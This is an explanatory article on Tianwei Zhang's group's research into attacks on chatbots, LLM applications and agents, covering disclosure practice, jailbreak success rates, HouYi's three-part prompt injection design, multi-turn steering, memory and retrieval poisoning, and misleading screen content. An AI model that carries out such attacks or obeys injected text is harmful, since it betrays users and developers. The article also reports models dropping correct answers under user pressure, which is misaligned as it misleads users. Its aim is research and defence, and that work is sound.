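# Tianwei Zhang's views on securing deployed language models and AI applications

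## Who Tianwei Zhang is and how the group reports flaws to vendors

Tianwei Zhang is a computer security researcher at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore. Much of Zhang's recent work concerns products that run on large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and answer a written input called a prompt. Zhang's university page, *Tianwei Zhang*, lists the posts of associate professor, Provost's Chair in Computing and, since 2024, deputy director of NTU's Cyber Security Research Centre. Zhang worked on computer systems before turning to language models. After a physics degree at Peking University and a doctorate in electrical engineering at Princeton, Zhang spent two years at Amazon working on cloud computing and smart-home devices, according to an older version of the page, and joined NTU in 2019. NTU's *Research Interests* page for the team still lists cloud servers,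 robots and self-driving cars alongside generative AI. The systems background shows in the AI papers, two of the best known of which start from SQL injection, an old way of slipping commands into a website's database through an ordinary input field.

### Where the views come from

Zhang's own statements come mainly from two talks in 2025. The first was a short April talk on testing models for safety, *Safety Benchmarking & Testing of Multimodal LLMs* (2025), at a workshop that the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI organised in Singapore. The second was a longer seminar on the security of AI agents, given on June 24 at IBISC, a laboratory in Évry, France. The abstract is in IBISC's *Séminaire de Dr. Tianwei Zhang* (2025), and the slides are public as *Securing the Mind and Body* (2025). The slides are terse, so they show what Zhang chose to present but seldom the argument behind it.

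Most of the detail is in co-authored papers, which makes it harder to attribute views to Zhang himself. *MASTERKEY* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studied the safeguards of commercial chatbots, and Zhang is the eighth of its nine authors. *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023), on which Zhang is the seventh of eleven authors, introduced an attack tool named HouYi and tested it on commercial products. NTU Singapore (2023), announcing the MasterKey results, credited Professor Liu Yang with leading the study and quoted Liu Yang and two doctoral students, Liu Yi and Deng Gelei. Lau (2024), in *AI vs AI*, a report for the Singapore news outlet TODAY, quoted Liu Yang and Liu Yi, and neither the announcement nor the report quoted Zhang. A recommendation in one of these papers is therefore a joint position, and "the group" is a set of collaborators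 at several universities, not one laboratory under Zhang's direction.

Zhang presented HouYi and several later attacks in the Évry slides under the label "Our Solution", so Zhang presumably stands behind those findings in outline. The slides have only one line about reporting flaws, which mentions acknowledgments from vendors and is followed by a few product names. Zhang did not discuss reporting in the April talk, but said that policies cannot entirely solve the safety problems of generative AI and gave this as a reason to work on technical solutions. The disclosure practices described below are those of the co-authors together.

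### Chatbots, applications and agents

When someone asks a chatbot what to cook with three leeks, the question goes more or less directly to the model, which returns an answer. Two safeguards may intervene, though they should not block a harmless question like this one. Safety alignment is training that makes the model refuse requests its developer forbids, and a moderation filter is a separate check on what goes into or comes out of the model.

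If they ask a meal-planning service instead, they are probably using an LLM-integrated application. Its developer has written standing instructions for the model, called the system prompt, which might be to act as a cook and reply only with recipes. The service combines the user's question with those instructions and sends the whole text to a language model, which usually belongs to another company. The service may also add text from a retrieval database (Zhang's slides call it a vector database), such as the user's saved recipes.

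An agent would go on to act. It could notice that there is no cream in the house, order some, and remember that the user dislikes nutmeg. Zhang compares the parts of an agent to those of a body: the user interface and sensors are eyes and ears, the system prompt is inherent knowledge, the model and its planner are the brain, the database is memory, and the connections to other software, or a robot's motors, are arms and legs. To a security researcher, each part is also a place where an attacker can get in.

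A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its provider's policy forbids. Prompt injection is input that makes an application follow an attacker's instructions instead of its developer's. If a user talks the meal planner into writing a sorting program, that is prompt injection but not a jailbreak, because no provider forbids sorting programs. It is still a problem for the developer, who pays for every word the model produces. Deng and colleagues also distinguish hijacking a model's task from getting round the service provider's restrictions. Attackers can combine the two, for instance by planting text in a retrieval database that leads the model to produce forbidden content. Injected text can also reach an application through a web page or an email that it reads, but Liu and colleagues tested only what a user can type.

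Whether a flaw is a jailbreak or an injection largely determines who should hear about it. A jailbreak concerns the company that runs the model, such as OpenAI or Google, while an injection concerns the application's developer, which may be a very small firm.

### What the group told vendors and what it published

Responsible disclosure means telling the affected vendor about a flaw before, or instead of, publishing its details. In the MasterKey study, Deng and colleagues tested OpenAI's chatbots, Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat. They write that they promptly reported successful jailbreaks and were working with the developers on testing and possible defences. They withheld the exact prompts that worked and said they would not release the full set "before issues are properly addressed". NTU Singapore also says the team reported the flaws immediately after the first successful attacks.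 Neither the university nor Lau gives any provider's reply.

The team withheld less than it might seem. On a project site, it posted the 85 jailbreak prompts it had started with, which came from a public website and earlier research, along with its test questions and instructions for fine-tuning the model that writes new jailbreaks. Reposting the old prompts added little risk, since anyone could already find them. The fine-tuning instructions are harder to reconcile with the decision to withhold, because they give a capable reader most of what is needed to make the kind of new prompts the team was trying to keep out of circulation.

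The HouYi study involved many more vendors. Liu and colleagues tested 36 applications, found 31 vulnerable, and say they sent their findings to all 36. Ten vendors confirmed the flaw. The published results show a dash in the vendor confirmation column for the other 21 vulnerable applications, which could mean that the vendor didn't reply, disagreed, or fixed the flaw without saying so.

The paper includes some of the vendors' replies. The developers of Parea, a tool that rewrites users' prompts to get better answers from a model, thanked the team and said they already knew about prompt injection and were addressing it. They called it "a critical security point for many companies in the LLM space". The developers of Writesonic, a writing assistant with more than 200,000 users, confirmed that its system prompt had leaked and acknowledged the possible consequences. Another vendor, unnamed in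 the paper, planned to add a protection system soon and asked the researchers to share what they had learned about defences. The team had little to offer in 2023, because HouYi had got past all six of the existing defences they tried. In these replies, the vendors acknowledged a problem and promised to work on it, but did not report a fix.

The researchers also used vendor replies as evidence. They had no access to any product's code or instructions, so when an application printed what looked like its system prompt, they could not tell whether the text was real or made up by the model, and they checked with the provider. In the published results, thirteen applications yielded a supposed system prompt, and nine of those belong to vendors that confirmed the vulnerability. For the other four, nobody outside the companies can be sure the leak was genuine. The other kinds of attack do not have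 this problem because their success is clear from the output, as when a meal planner prints a sorting program.

Liu and colleagues write that they name only the applications whose makers acknowledged the flaw and gave permission: Notion, Parea and Writesonic. Notion, a workspace product with over 20 million users, is by far the largest. The paper also names PromptPerfect, a tool for improving prompts, in an example of an injection, and Zhang's June 2025 slides list it with the other three among the applications the team breached. The permission statement does not include PromptPerfect, though its maker may well have agreed at some point.

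The remaining products appear under aliases, each with a sentence on what the product does. The researchers picked their targets from a single public directory of AI tools, and some of the descriptions are distinctive (one service pairs ChatGPT with the wisdom of Buddha). A reader could probably have used the directory to identify several of the products, including some whose makers had confirmed nothing.

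The paper discloses more about Writesonic than about any other product. It prints the leaked system prompt and describes how the team used it to build a working imitation, which answered test questions much as the original did. Liu and colleagues treat system prompts as developers' intellectual property. They also state that they made no unauthorised disclosure of information about the original prompts. This implies that Writesonic agreed to the printing, though the permission they describe is for naming the product. Printing the prompt also had some public value, because customers might like to know that it told the assistant to keep a positive bias towards the company and to recommend its products whenever a user asked for a comparison.

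The HouYi paper also prints inputs that worked on named products, while the MasterKey paper omits its exact working prompts. The likely harm explains a good part of the difference. A working jailbreak against a general chatbot can give anyone content that the provider considers dangerous, whereas a working injection against a writing assistant makes one company, which has already been warned, lose some money or a trade secret.

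### What withholding costs

Outsiders cannot repeat the MasterKey measurement without the prompts, and they would also need the same chatbots. The main figure is an average query success rate of 21.58%, where the query success rate is the share of test queries that draw a forbidden answer from the model. Another team could retrain the attack model from the published instructions, but the retrained model would generate different prompts, and a different score would be hard to interpret.

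The chatbots also change. Liu and colleagues warn that some of the flaws they found may stop being reproducible because vendors add protections or the underlying models change. By late 2026, this has happened to both the chatbots and the applications of 2023. Releasing the MasterKey prompts today would let historians of the subject check the examples, but no one could rerun the experiment.

Later studies have handled disclosure differently. *ADVERSA* (2026), which measures how well chatbot safeguards hold up over long conversations, omits its successful prompts but offers the full materials to researchers on request. Its author did not notify vendors beforehand, reasoning that the prompts relied on widely known kinds of framing and exposed no new technical flaw. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026), a study of systems in which AI agents buy and pay, follows standard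 software security practice more closely. The researchers notified three vendors on July 6, 2026, left exploit code and exact code locations out of the preprint, and planned to release everything on October 4. Google's reward programme declined the reports about Google's system, and the other two vendors had not replied when the preprint appeared.

A fixed date prevents a vendor from postponing publication by doing nothing. The MasterKey condition has no deadline, and for jailbreaks it may never be met. NTU Singapore itself describes patching as an endlessly repeating cycle, with an attack model that can produce new prompts after each repair. But a 90-day deadline suits jailbreaks badly for the same reason. Software vendors can usually fix a specific flaw in three months, whereas a chatbot provider might block one wording and still be vulnerable to similar ones on the day of release. Access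 on request seems to suit this material better. It would have let other researchers test the MasterKey figures while the 2023 chatbots were still running.

### Proposals for reporting and for protecting researchers

Zhang's co-authors had to find each vendor's contact point and write to each one. At the workshop where Zhang spoke in April 2025, Shayne Longpre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed a framework for responsible disclosure (*Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025*, 2025). A working system followed a year later with *FLARE-AI* (2026), for which Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 existing channels for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. They concluded that AI flaw reporting is "decades behind" its counterpart in software. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. The forms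 ask for between 7 and 53 pieces of information, and only three of the 12 channels let reporters stay anonymous.

The difference between jailbreak and injection also complicates reporting. Google's vulnerability programme, for example, accepts three of its four categories of prompt attack and sends reports of forbidden content elsewhere, so a researcher has to classify a flaw correctly to find the right form. Longpre and colleagues also found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors whose models may have the same weakness. After a study like MasterKey, whose prompts worked on several companies' chatbots, the researchers therefore have to notify each company themselves.

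Their remedy, FLARE-AI, is an open-source form with six required fields. The reporter fills it in once and can send the result to any number of developers, government agencies and public databases of AI incidents. The form also asks which version of a model the flaw affects and how the reporter reached it, details that developers said they need and that most existing forms leave out. FLARE-AI would have spared the MasterKey team some work, but it would probably have helped less with HouYi, where most of the recipients were small application makers who may have nobody assigned to read a machine-readable report. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that smaller developers would find the system harder to adopt, and that they consulted mostly North American and European organisations. They have not yet measured whether it increases reporting or speeds up repairs.

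In *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a Stanford HAI policy brief, researchers point out that leading companies' terms of service prohibit outside safety research, including jailbreaking, so those who do it risk bans or legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, a promise of protection for people who test in good faith. Zhang's co-authors, Deng and colleagues, cut their experiment on Baidu's chatbot Ernie down to 20 prompts, partly because it suspended accounts after repeated failed jailbreak attempts.

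In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs vulnerability-reporting programmes for other firms, published a standard safe harbour for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). A firm that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI testing as authorised, take no legal action, grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and support the researcher if a third party brings a claim. The promise covers only systems that the firm owns or controls. This limit matters for tests like HouYi's because the company that owns the application often doesn't own the model behind it. For example, a meal-planning firm could authorise a test, and its model supplier could still suspend the account.

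*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that AI companies can publish testing permissions and promise not to retaliate without waiting for legislation. Under its proposal, researchers would have to follow responsible disclosure and not exfiltrate or misuse sensitive information. The group's habit of telling vendors first fits the disclosure condition well. The ban on exfiltration is harder to meet, because getting an application to reveal its system prompt takes confidential text out of it, and the HouYi team did this deliberately to show that it was possible. A safe harbour for such work would have to specify whether a researcher may extract a prompt as proof and what may happen to the text afterwards.

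## Why the safeguards of chatbots fail

In the June 2025 slides, Zhang writes that generative AI models are "known to be unsafe" and lists jailbreaks among the faults of the model itself, along with prompt injection, hallucination (made-up output) and bias. Zhang gives no argument for this on the slide. In joint papers, Zhang and coauthors argue more fully that safety alignment is brittle and fails under small changes of wording or context.

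### Old prompts stop working

The earliest of these papers tested prompts that ordinary users had already written. In *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) collected 78 jailbreak prompts from a public website and combined each with 40 questions, five for each of eight uses that OpenAI's policy forbade. They tried every combination five times on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT, and judged the answers to all 31,200 queries by hand. Nearly all the prompts (97%) used pretence, placing the forbidden question inside a role or a fictional scene.

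GPT-3.5 gave a forbidden answer in 87.2% of jailbreak attempts and GPT-4 in 74.6%. One passage in the paper attributes the 87.2% to GPT-4, but the paper's counts show that it belongs to GPT-3.5. Both figures overstate the effect of jailbreaking, because the models answered every question about two of the eight uses, political campaigning and high-risk government decisions, without a jailbreak. One of the campaign questions asks how best to target young voters, which seems harmless, whereas the policy was mainly about things like mass-produced campaign material. Without those two categories, GPT-4's rate falls to about 66%. GPT-4 gave a forbidden answer about 5% of the time when the same questions were asked plainly, so it did have working refusals, and a change of framing removed most of them.

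The prompts were also changing quickly. In one family of role-play prompts, a version from late February 2023 worked in 93 of 200 attempts, and a version from early March worked in all 200. Liu and colleagues think that OpenAI had learned to block the older wording and that users had rewritten it.

Later that year, Deng and colleagues tried MasterKey's 85 starting prompts, some of them from the earlier paper, on four chatbot services. GPT-3.5 gave a forbidden answer in 21% of attempts and GPT-4 in 7%, compared with about 83% and 64% for the same four kinds of content in the earlier study. Some of the difference may come from the set-up, since Deng and colleagues tested the public chatbot services and the earlier team apparently queried the models directly. But Deng and colleagues also remark that many of the collected prompts no longer worked on newer versions. A provider can evidently block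 known wordings within months, which weakens the strongest version of the brittleness claim.

### Filters around the model

Deng and colleagues also compared what providers said they forbade with what their chatbots refused. They read the policies of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Baidu, sorted the bans into ten categories, and asked the chatbots five questions in each. All four companies banned illegal activity, harmful or abusive content, violations of privacy and adult content, and their chatbots refused direct questions in those categories. In other categories, the chatbots' behavior differed from the policies. For example, OpenAI's policy ruled out political campaigning, but its models answered the campaign questions freely. The sample campaign question, about winning over swing voters, is as innocent as the one about young voters, so the choice of questions may explain part of the gap.

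The 85 existing prompts succeeded only 0.4% of the time on Google's Bard and 0.6% on Microsoft's Bing Chat. Bing Chat ran on GPT-4, but the prompts succeeded about eleven times as often on OpenAI's own GPT-4 service, so the underlying model is unlikely to explain the difference.

Deng and colleagues inferred from the behaviour of Bard and Bing Chat that both had an extra moderation filter. The filter seemed to check the answer as the model produced it and to stop the output if it found forbidden words or a forbidden meaning. They found no sign of a filter on the user's question. They call this account an approximation because they could not see the real design. If it is roughly right, a jailbreak has to get past both the model's training and a separate filter.

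### What the 21.58% means

MasterKey's attack model produced ten variants of each of the 85 originals, and the researchers tried each variant with 20 forbidden questions on each service. The paper breaks the query success rate down by type of content, and averaging over the four types gives these rates for each service:

| Chatbot service | Existing prompts | MasterKey prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 21.1% | 43.7% |
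| GPT-4 | 7.2% | 14.5% |
| Bard | 0.4% | 14.5% |
| Bing Chat | 0.6% | 13.6% |
| Mean of all four | 7.3% | 21.6% |
| Mean without GPT-3.5 | 2.8% | 14.2% |

GPT-3.5, the weakest of the four services, substantially raises the overall success rate of 21.58%. On the other three, about one query in seven succeeded. But the improvement over existing prompts is larger without GPT-3.5, a fivefold increase instead of a threefold one.

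Bing Chat was far safer than GPT-4 against existing prompts but hardly safer against the new ones, so Microsoft's added protections stopped familiar attacks much better than unfamiliar ones. Ordinary rewording was not enough to produce this effect. When the researchers had GPT-4 rewrite the prompts, the success rate stayed near 2% on both Bard and Bing Chat. In a small trial on Baidu's Ernie, the new prompts succeeded 6.45% of the time after being translated into Chinese, so they remained somewhat effective in another language.

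The measure overstates the harm because Deng and colleagues counted an answer as a success if the chatbot attempted the forbidden task, without checking whether the content was correct. A useless recipe for something dangerous counts the same as a working one. The measure also understates what an attacker can do, because it averages over hundreds of prompts. Only 26% of the generated prompts ever worked, and the researchers think a handful of very effective ones accounted for much of the success. An attacker needs only one of those, so it would be more useful to know how long it takes to find one.

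### What a conversation does to a model

Each prompt in these tests was a single message. Other papers by the group study what happens when the user keeps talking. In the first, *The Earth is Flat because*, which does not involve forbidden content, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model would stick to a fact it had right. They took 1,500 easy questions, kept those that each model answered correctly, and argued for a wrong answer over up to four turns. After each turn, they asked the original question again as multiple choice and left this check out of the conversation history. This let them distinguish a model that only agreed with the user in its reply from one whose answer had really changed.

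GPT-4 gave up 20.7% of its correct answers, the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT 50.1%, and Llama-2-7B, a small open model, 78.2%. False but logical-sounding arguments generally worked better than appeals to authority, appeals to emotion, or plain repetition.

In *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) tested whether models would abandon correct answers without being given any argument against them. (The first author is Qingjie Zhang of Tsinghua University, and Tianwei Zhang is sixth of the preprint's seven authors.) After a model had answered a yes-or-no question, they asked whether it was sure and told it to think and answer again. GPT-4o abandoned 11.3% of its correct answers, the early reasoning model o1-preview 13.2%, and Llama-3.1-8B 58.8%. The neutral question "Are you sure?" had much the same effect inside a similar Llama model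 as "You are wrong." When a model overturned a correct answer, the follow-up message tended to influence the result more than the original question did.

Neither experiment involved a refusal, so they bear on jailbreaks only if the same readiness to follow the latest message also weakens safety training, which neither team tested. A model that never changed its answer would not be the solution, because it would fail users who are right. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) tested models on both knowledge and safety questions, with some users who were right and others who were misleading.

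Some newer models can still be persuaded to deny facts. In one conversation printed in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026), DeepSeek Reasoner V3.2 resists at first, then says the Earth is flat once the user makes the question one of personal trust. This single example doesn't show how often this happens. Huang, Kwak and An (2026) ran a larger test in *Vulnerability of LLMs’ Stated Belief?* and found that the limits of current fixes depend heavily on the model.

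The direct evidence on safety comes from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, on which Tianwei Zhang is the third of eight authors. They took 50 requests that a model should refuse and used another model, writing as the user, to steer a conversation towards each one over at most seven turns. GPT-4o complied fully with 94.5% of the requests, Gemini 2.0 Flash with 96.1% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 74.0%. These figures are not comparable with MasterKey's, because this study allows retries and counts a request as a safety failure if any turn succeeds, whereas MasterKey counted every query separately.

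Li and colleagues conclude that models which look robust on single questions can fail badly in conversation. In their comparison, attacks clearly succeeded more often in conversation, but GPT-4o was not robust to single messages either. The best single-message attack they list succeeded on 70.5% of requests with GPT-4o and 39.5% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

They then tried to show that the history of the conversation causes the failure, by keeping the final request the same and changing what came before it. The model complied less when they shuffled the earlier turns, even though the content was identical, and when they inserted a refusal, especially late in the conversation. This is good evidence that history matters, but weaker evidence that it is the main cause. When they removed the accumulated history altogether in a test on Llama-3-8B, the method's success rate fell by 25.5%, the largest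 drop from removing any one component. But the full method had succeeded on 94% of requests in that test, so roughly 70% must still have succeeded without the history.

The set-up also favoured an attacker more than an ordinary chat window does, because the researchers controlled which of the model's earlier replies stayed in the history. Someone using a chatbot's website normally cannot rewrite its replies.

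### Refusals that are only a few words deep

Qi and colleagues offered a rival explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). They argued that safety training mainly changes the first few words a model produces. Refusals tend to open in the same few ways, so a model can learn to be safe by learning those openings. If an attacker gets the model past the opening, the training has little effect on the rest of the answer.

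This explains why role-play prompts work, since they give the model some other way to begin. It also fits one of Li and colleagues' results better than their own emphasis on a developing conversation does. They measured a pattern of activity inside Llama-3-8B that earlier researchers had linked to refusing. The measurement was 2.35 for a direct request, 0.13 after one turn of steering, and about zero after two more, so nearly all of the change came in the first turn. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the model can go from refusing to complying in a single step.

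The two explanations can both be true. Each reply has its own opening, and earlier turns may work by making a refusal less likely there. But Qi and colleagues' idea does not explain the factual experiments, because a model that abandons a correct answer about the Bible or the shape of the Earth has no refusal to skip. Those results suggest that models have a more general tendency to go along with whatever text they are given. This tendency may also cause jailbreaks, but that is still a guess.

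### What a jailbreak costs now

Even the models in Li and colleagues' 2026 paper were well behind the frontier when it appeared. Some providers have also built much stronger versions of the kind of filter that Deng and colleagues inferred in Bard and Bing Chat. Anthropic reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) that filtering both questions and answers cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. Li and colleagues reported a 74% success rate against the same model, presumably without those filters. Anthropic's test concentrated on weapons of mass destruction, so it is weak evidence of how well a chatbot refuses other requests, such as writing harassment.

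The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measured how long experts needed to get past models' safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two models released six months apart. Testers took about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many questions about biological misuse, in the first model and more than seven hours in the second. They still found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested.

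A safeguard that takes an expert seven hours to break will stop nearly everyone who would once have copied a prompt from a website, though probably not a determined and skilled group. The 2023 picture, in which a widely shared script could defeat safeguards, is therefore out of date, at least for the most dangerous subjects at the most careful companies. A model's trained refusals still depend heavily on framing and context, and the best evidence of improvement comes from systems that no longer rely on those refusals alone.

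## Where applications and agents can be attacked

An agent that can be jailbroken like a chatbot may do worse than produce forbidden text, because it reads strangers' documents and spends its user's money.

Suppose the meal planner becomes a household agent. It follows its developer's system prompt, looks up recipes and the family's tastes in a retrieval database, reads shop pages on a phone, checks the fridge through a camera, and places orders with a supermarket's own agent. These tasks cover the four places where Zhang's June 2025 slides locate the threats: the system prompt, the database, the user interface and sensors, and collaboration with other agents. Zhang assumes that anyone outside the system, including the user, may be hostile.

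The slides sort the damage into three kinds standard in computer security. An attack on integrity changes what the agent does, such as making it order the wrong food. An attack on confidentiality makes it reveal private information, such as the family's address or the developer's system prompt. An attack on availability stops it or slows it severely.

Zhang also claims that because agents run automatically, attacks on them could too, "without being noticed", and that a threat can spread through the system and grow. A chatbot user, by contrast, sees each answer. The slides give no evidence for this claim, but a 2026 experiment on agents that read in the background provides some. The map comes from Zhang's own slides, and the experiments are Zhang's joint work with other researchers.

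### The system prompt

A user can attack an application by typing malicious instructions into it, which is called prompt injection. Liu and colleagues first tried injection techniques from early 2023 on ten commercial applications, and most of them failed. Some applications treated whatever the user typed as material to analyse, so they commented on an order to ignore earlier instructions instead of following it. Others only displayed answers in a fixed format, or stopped waiting when the model took too long.

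The team then built HouYi, which adapts to its target. It uses a language model to guess the developer's instructions from the product's documentation and sample answers, writes an input to suit them, and revises it based on the replies. The team tried five kinds of misuse, including leaking the system prompt, writing spam and writing unrelated code. At least one worked on 31 of the 36 applications they tested, or 86.1%. That count is slightly generous because it includes two general chatbots. In the first trial, the researchers considered it weak evidence when such a chatbot answered an off-topic question, since answering questions is its job.

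Three of the five applications that resisted injection used specialised models for jobs like storytelling or customer service, and presumably an attacker could make those models do little else. A fourth parsed, refined and reformatted the model's output before showing it. The fifth combined a language model with a text-to-speech model, which Liu and colleagues thought made injection harder but not impossible. As they describe them, none of these features was meant to stop injection. The household agent could not use a specialised model because it needs a general-purpose one to plan.

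Liu and colleagues estimate what misuse of one free product, Parea, could cost its developer. Model suppliers charge by the token, a word or piece of a word. At 90,000 tokens a minute and $0.002 per 1,000 tokens, an attacker would cost Parea $0.18 a minute, or $259.20 a day. This assumes the attacker runs the product at that rate day and night without Parea noticing. Liu and colleagues also write of losses in the millions of dollars. At this rate, attackers would have to misuse all 31 products for a full year to cause losses that large, about $2.9 million. A simple cap on each user's requests would reduce the figure considerably.

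### The comparison with SQL injection

HouYi's design comes from SQL injection. A website may build a database command by pasting a visitor's search terms into a template written in SQL, the database's language. If the visitor types text that ends the template's command early and adds another, the database runs the visitor's data as a command. Zhang's slides divide such an attack into an enclosure that ends the original command, a payload, and formatting that keeps the result valid. HouYi's inputs also have three parts. A separator makes the model treat its earlier task as finished, a disruptor contains the attacker's request, and a framework component resembles ordinary use so that the application accepts the input and displays the answer.

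The comparison with SQL injection helped the team see that earlier injections lacked a good way to close off the developer's context. But one of their tests shows the comparison's limits. When they ran HouYi with one type of separator at a time, special characters, which most resemble SQL's punctuation, broke into the fewest applications. Separators that relied on meaning, by referring to the application's own task, did best. A quotation mark can end a database command because SQL has an exact grammar, but language models have no equally exact marker for the end of a task, so the attacker has to make the change of subject convincing.

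David C (2025), a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, goes further in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* and calls the comparison dangerous. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by keeping the command separate from the user's input, so the database never runs the input as a command. A language model receives instructions and data as one run of text and predicts the next token, and nothing in it enforces a boundary between the two. Web developers who think of prompt injection as a kind of SQL injection will therefore expect a similar fix, though there may never be one.

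David C prefers an older idea from computer security, the confused deputy, which is a program that an outsider tricks into using its special privileges on the outsider's behalf. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model "inherently confusable".

This objection does little to weaken Zhang's analogy as an explanation of how the attack works, which is mainly how the slides use it. It matters more for structured queries, one of the possible defences Zhang lists, whose name recalls the fix for databases. David C regards methods that mark out data for the model as attempts to impose a distinction between data and instructions on a technology that lacks one. HouYi's first trial suggests that models do make the distinction to some degree, since many applications treated typed commands as data until they received a better-crafted input, but they don't make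 it reliably. David C advises developers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker can directly use every tool the model can call, including the family's payment card in the case of the household agent.

### Poisoned documents and hijacked plans

The household agent also treats what it retrieves as knowledge. If a stranger can add a recipe to its collection, the model may later receive the stranger's text alongside the user's question.

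Deng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *PANDORA*, tested this on GPTs, the customised versions of ChatGPT that users can build with their own documents and share. With poisoned documents, GPTs running on GPT-3.5 gave forbidden answers in 64.3% of attempts and those running on GPT-4 in 34.8%. Plain questions to ChatGPT succeeded 3.0% and 1.0% of the time, respectively. The researchers call the test preliminary, and the comparison doesn't isolate the documents' effect, because whoever builds a GPT also writes its standing instructions. The study is good evidence that OpenAI's checks missed harmful uploads. Because the attacker owned the whole application, it offers little evidence that an outsider could poison somebody else's database.

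In *Towards Hijacking the Actions of Large Language Model-based Applications*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) set database poisoning aside because they think operators maintain these databases well and attackers seldom get the access they need. (Tianwei Zhang is the last of the seven authors, and the first is Yuyang Zhang.) Their attacker can only type requests to the application. The attacker first gets the application to reveal stored text related to a harmful action, then sends an innocent-looking request that leads the application to fetch that text again and assemble the harmful instruction itself. Filters that look for harmful wording in the request find very little. The slides compare this to return-oriented programming, in which an attacker chains together fragments of code already in a computer's memory instead of bringing in new code.

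The attack succeeded 84.3% of the time on average against coding assistants, medical assistants and tools that write database queries. An attack counted as successful if the model produced a harmful plan. The researchers didn't study whether the tools would carry out the plan, which they say depends on the tools. For example, a plan to delete a database does no damage if the account used to run it has read-only access.

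The two papers differ on poisoning partly because they cover different kinds of databases. A hospital controls who writes to its records, while anyone can upload a file to their own GPT. Agents with long-term memory are a harder case because they write to the database themselves.

### Agents that remember what they read

Two papers from 2026 examine agent memory, and Tianwei Zhang is the last and corresponding author of the first. In *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal agents that became popular early that year. Its heartbeat function wakes the agent at intervals to check email, news and messages. The function runs in the same session as the user's conversation, and by default the user sees nothing unless the agent raises an alert. So even if nobody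 injects an instruction, a false claim in a post the user never saw can enter the agent's working context, move into its permanent notes, and appear in its advice days later.

To test this, the team built a private copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and planted posts that recommended software with known security holes, financial products with hidden flaws, and academic papers that don't exist. The agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. After an agent read a planted post, the researchers asked it to save its notes, opened a new session, and gave it a task where the false claim would matter. The percentages below are for agents without web search.

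| How the user asked the agent to save | Directed to the post: saved | Directed to the post: later misled | One post in twenty: saved | One post in twenty: later misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Casual hint | 26.7% | 17.8% | 8.9% | 4.4% |
| Polite request | 40.0% | 24.4% | 17.8% | 11.1% |
| Direct instruction | 64.4% | 42.2% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Told to review the whole session | 91.1% | 75.6% | 28.9% | 17.8% |

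The paper's headline figure of 76% comes from the bottom row, where the researchers sent the agent straight to the false post, then told it to review everything and save what was useful. The rate is 4.4% in a more ordinary case, where the agent browses a mixed feed for a user who casually hints about notes. The percentages fit 45 runs per condition, so 4.4% would be two runs. The effect is real but small in everyday use, at least with this model and with posts that the attacker didn't tailor to the victim. In the worst case with a mixed feed, web search reduced the rate from 17.8% to 11.1%.

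Agreement among commenters misled the agents more than a moderator's authority did, and an attacker can create a crowd of accounts more easily than become a moderator. The agent's configured personality also mattered, with a "bold" agent following the false post 61.1% of the time in single-session tests and a "skeptical" one 16.7%.

The experiment supports Zhang's remark about attacks that nobody notices, although it included no human users who might have noticed the attack. It used the January 24, 2026 version of OpenClaw. Developers later proposed removing uneventful heartbeat turns from the session record. The researchers consider this a partial fix because the agent would still read outside content in the session it shares with the user.

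The second paper, *MemMorph* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), on which Tianwei Zhang is seventh of eight authors, assumes a more capable attacker. The researchers planted three false records in an agent's memory that held 300 genuine ones. The false records looked like ordinary facts, incident reports and company policies, and none told the agent what to do. Instead, they made a risky tool seem the sensible choice, such as one that shuts down a server when the agent should first have examined its logs. Across ten models, the attack steered the agent's choice of tool up to 85.9% of the time.

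The attacker in *MemMorph* cannot alter the agent's model, tools or instructions, but can practise on a local imitation with the same tools and system prompt template. The attacker can plant records in the agent's memory either through a compromised memory store or through ordinary conversation. Someone who has broken into the memory store can probably do a lot of harm in simpler ways. Conversation is easier, but it endangers other people only if the agent keeps one memory for several users, as a family's meal planner or a company's support agent might.

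### Screens, signs and other agents

An agent that operates a phone usually works from screenshots, so anything on the screen is input, including an app's icon, the wallpaper and a picture on a shopping page. In *Systematic Categorization, Construction and Evaluation of New Attacks against Multi-modal Mobile GUI*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested six such agents on two real phones and a simulated one. Inconspicuous text on a product picture made every image-reading agent choose the attacker's product over a clearly better one, and the text-reading agents did so 94.4% of the time.

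The success of other attacks depended on how the developer had built the agent. A misleading app icon fooled three agents in 83% of trials but never fooled AppAgent, which numbers everything clickable on the screen before choosing. AppAgent did worse than those three when a malicious app tried to extract the user's instructions. In a larger test on recorded phone tasks, adding long-term memory to one agent reduced the theft of private information from 65% to 14%, apparently because the agent kept to its original task. However, the memory also made attacks on integrity and availability succeed more often.

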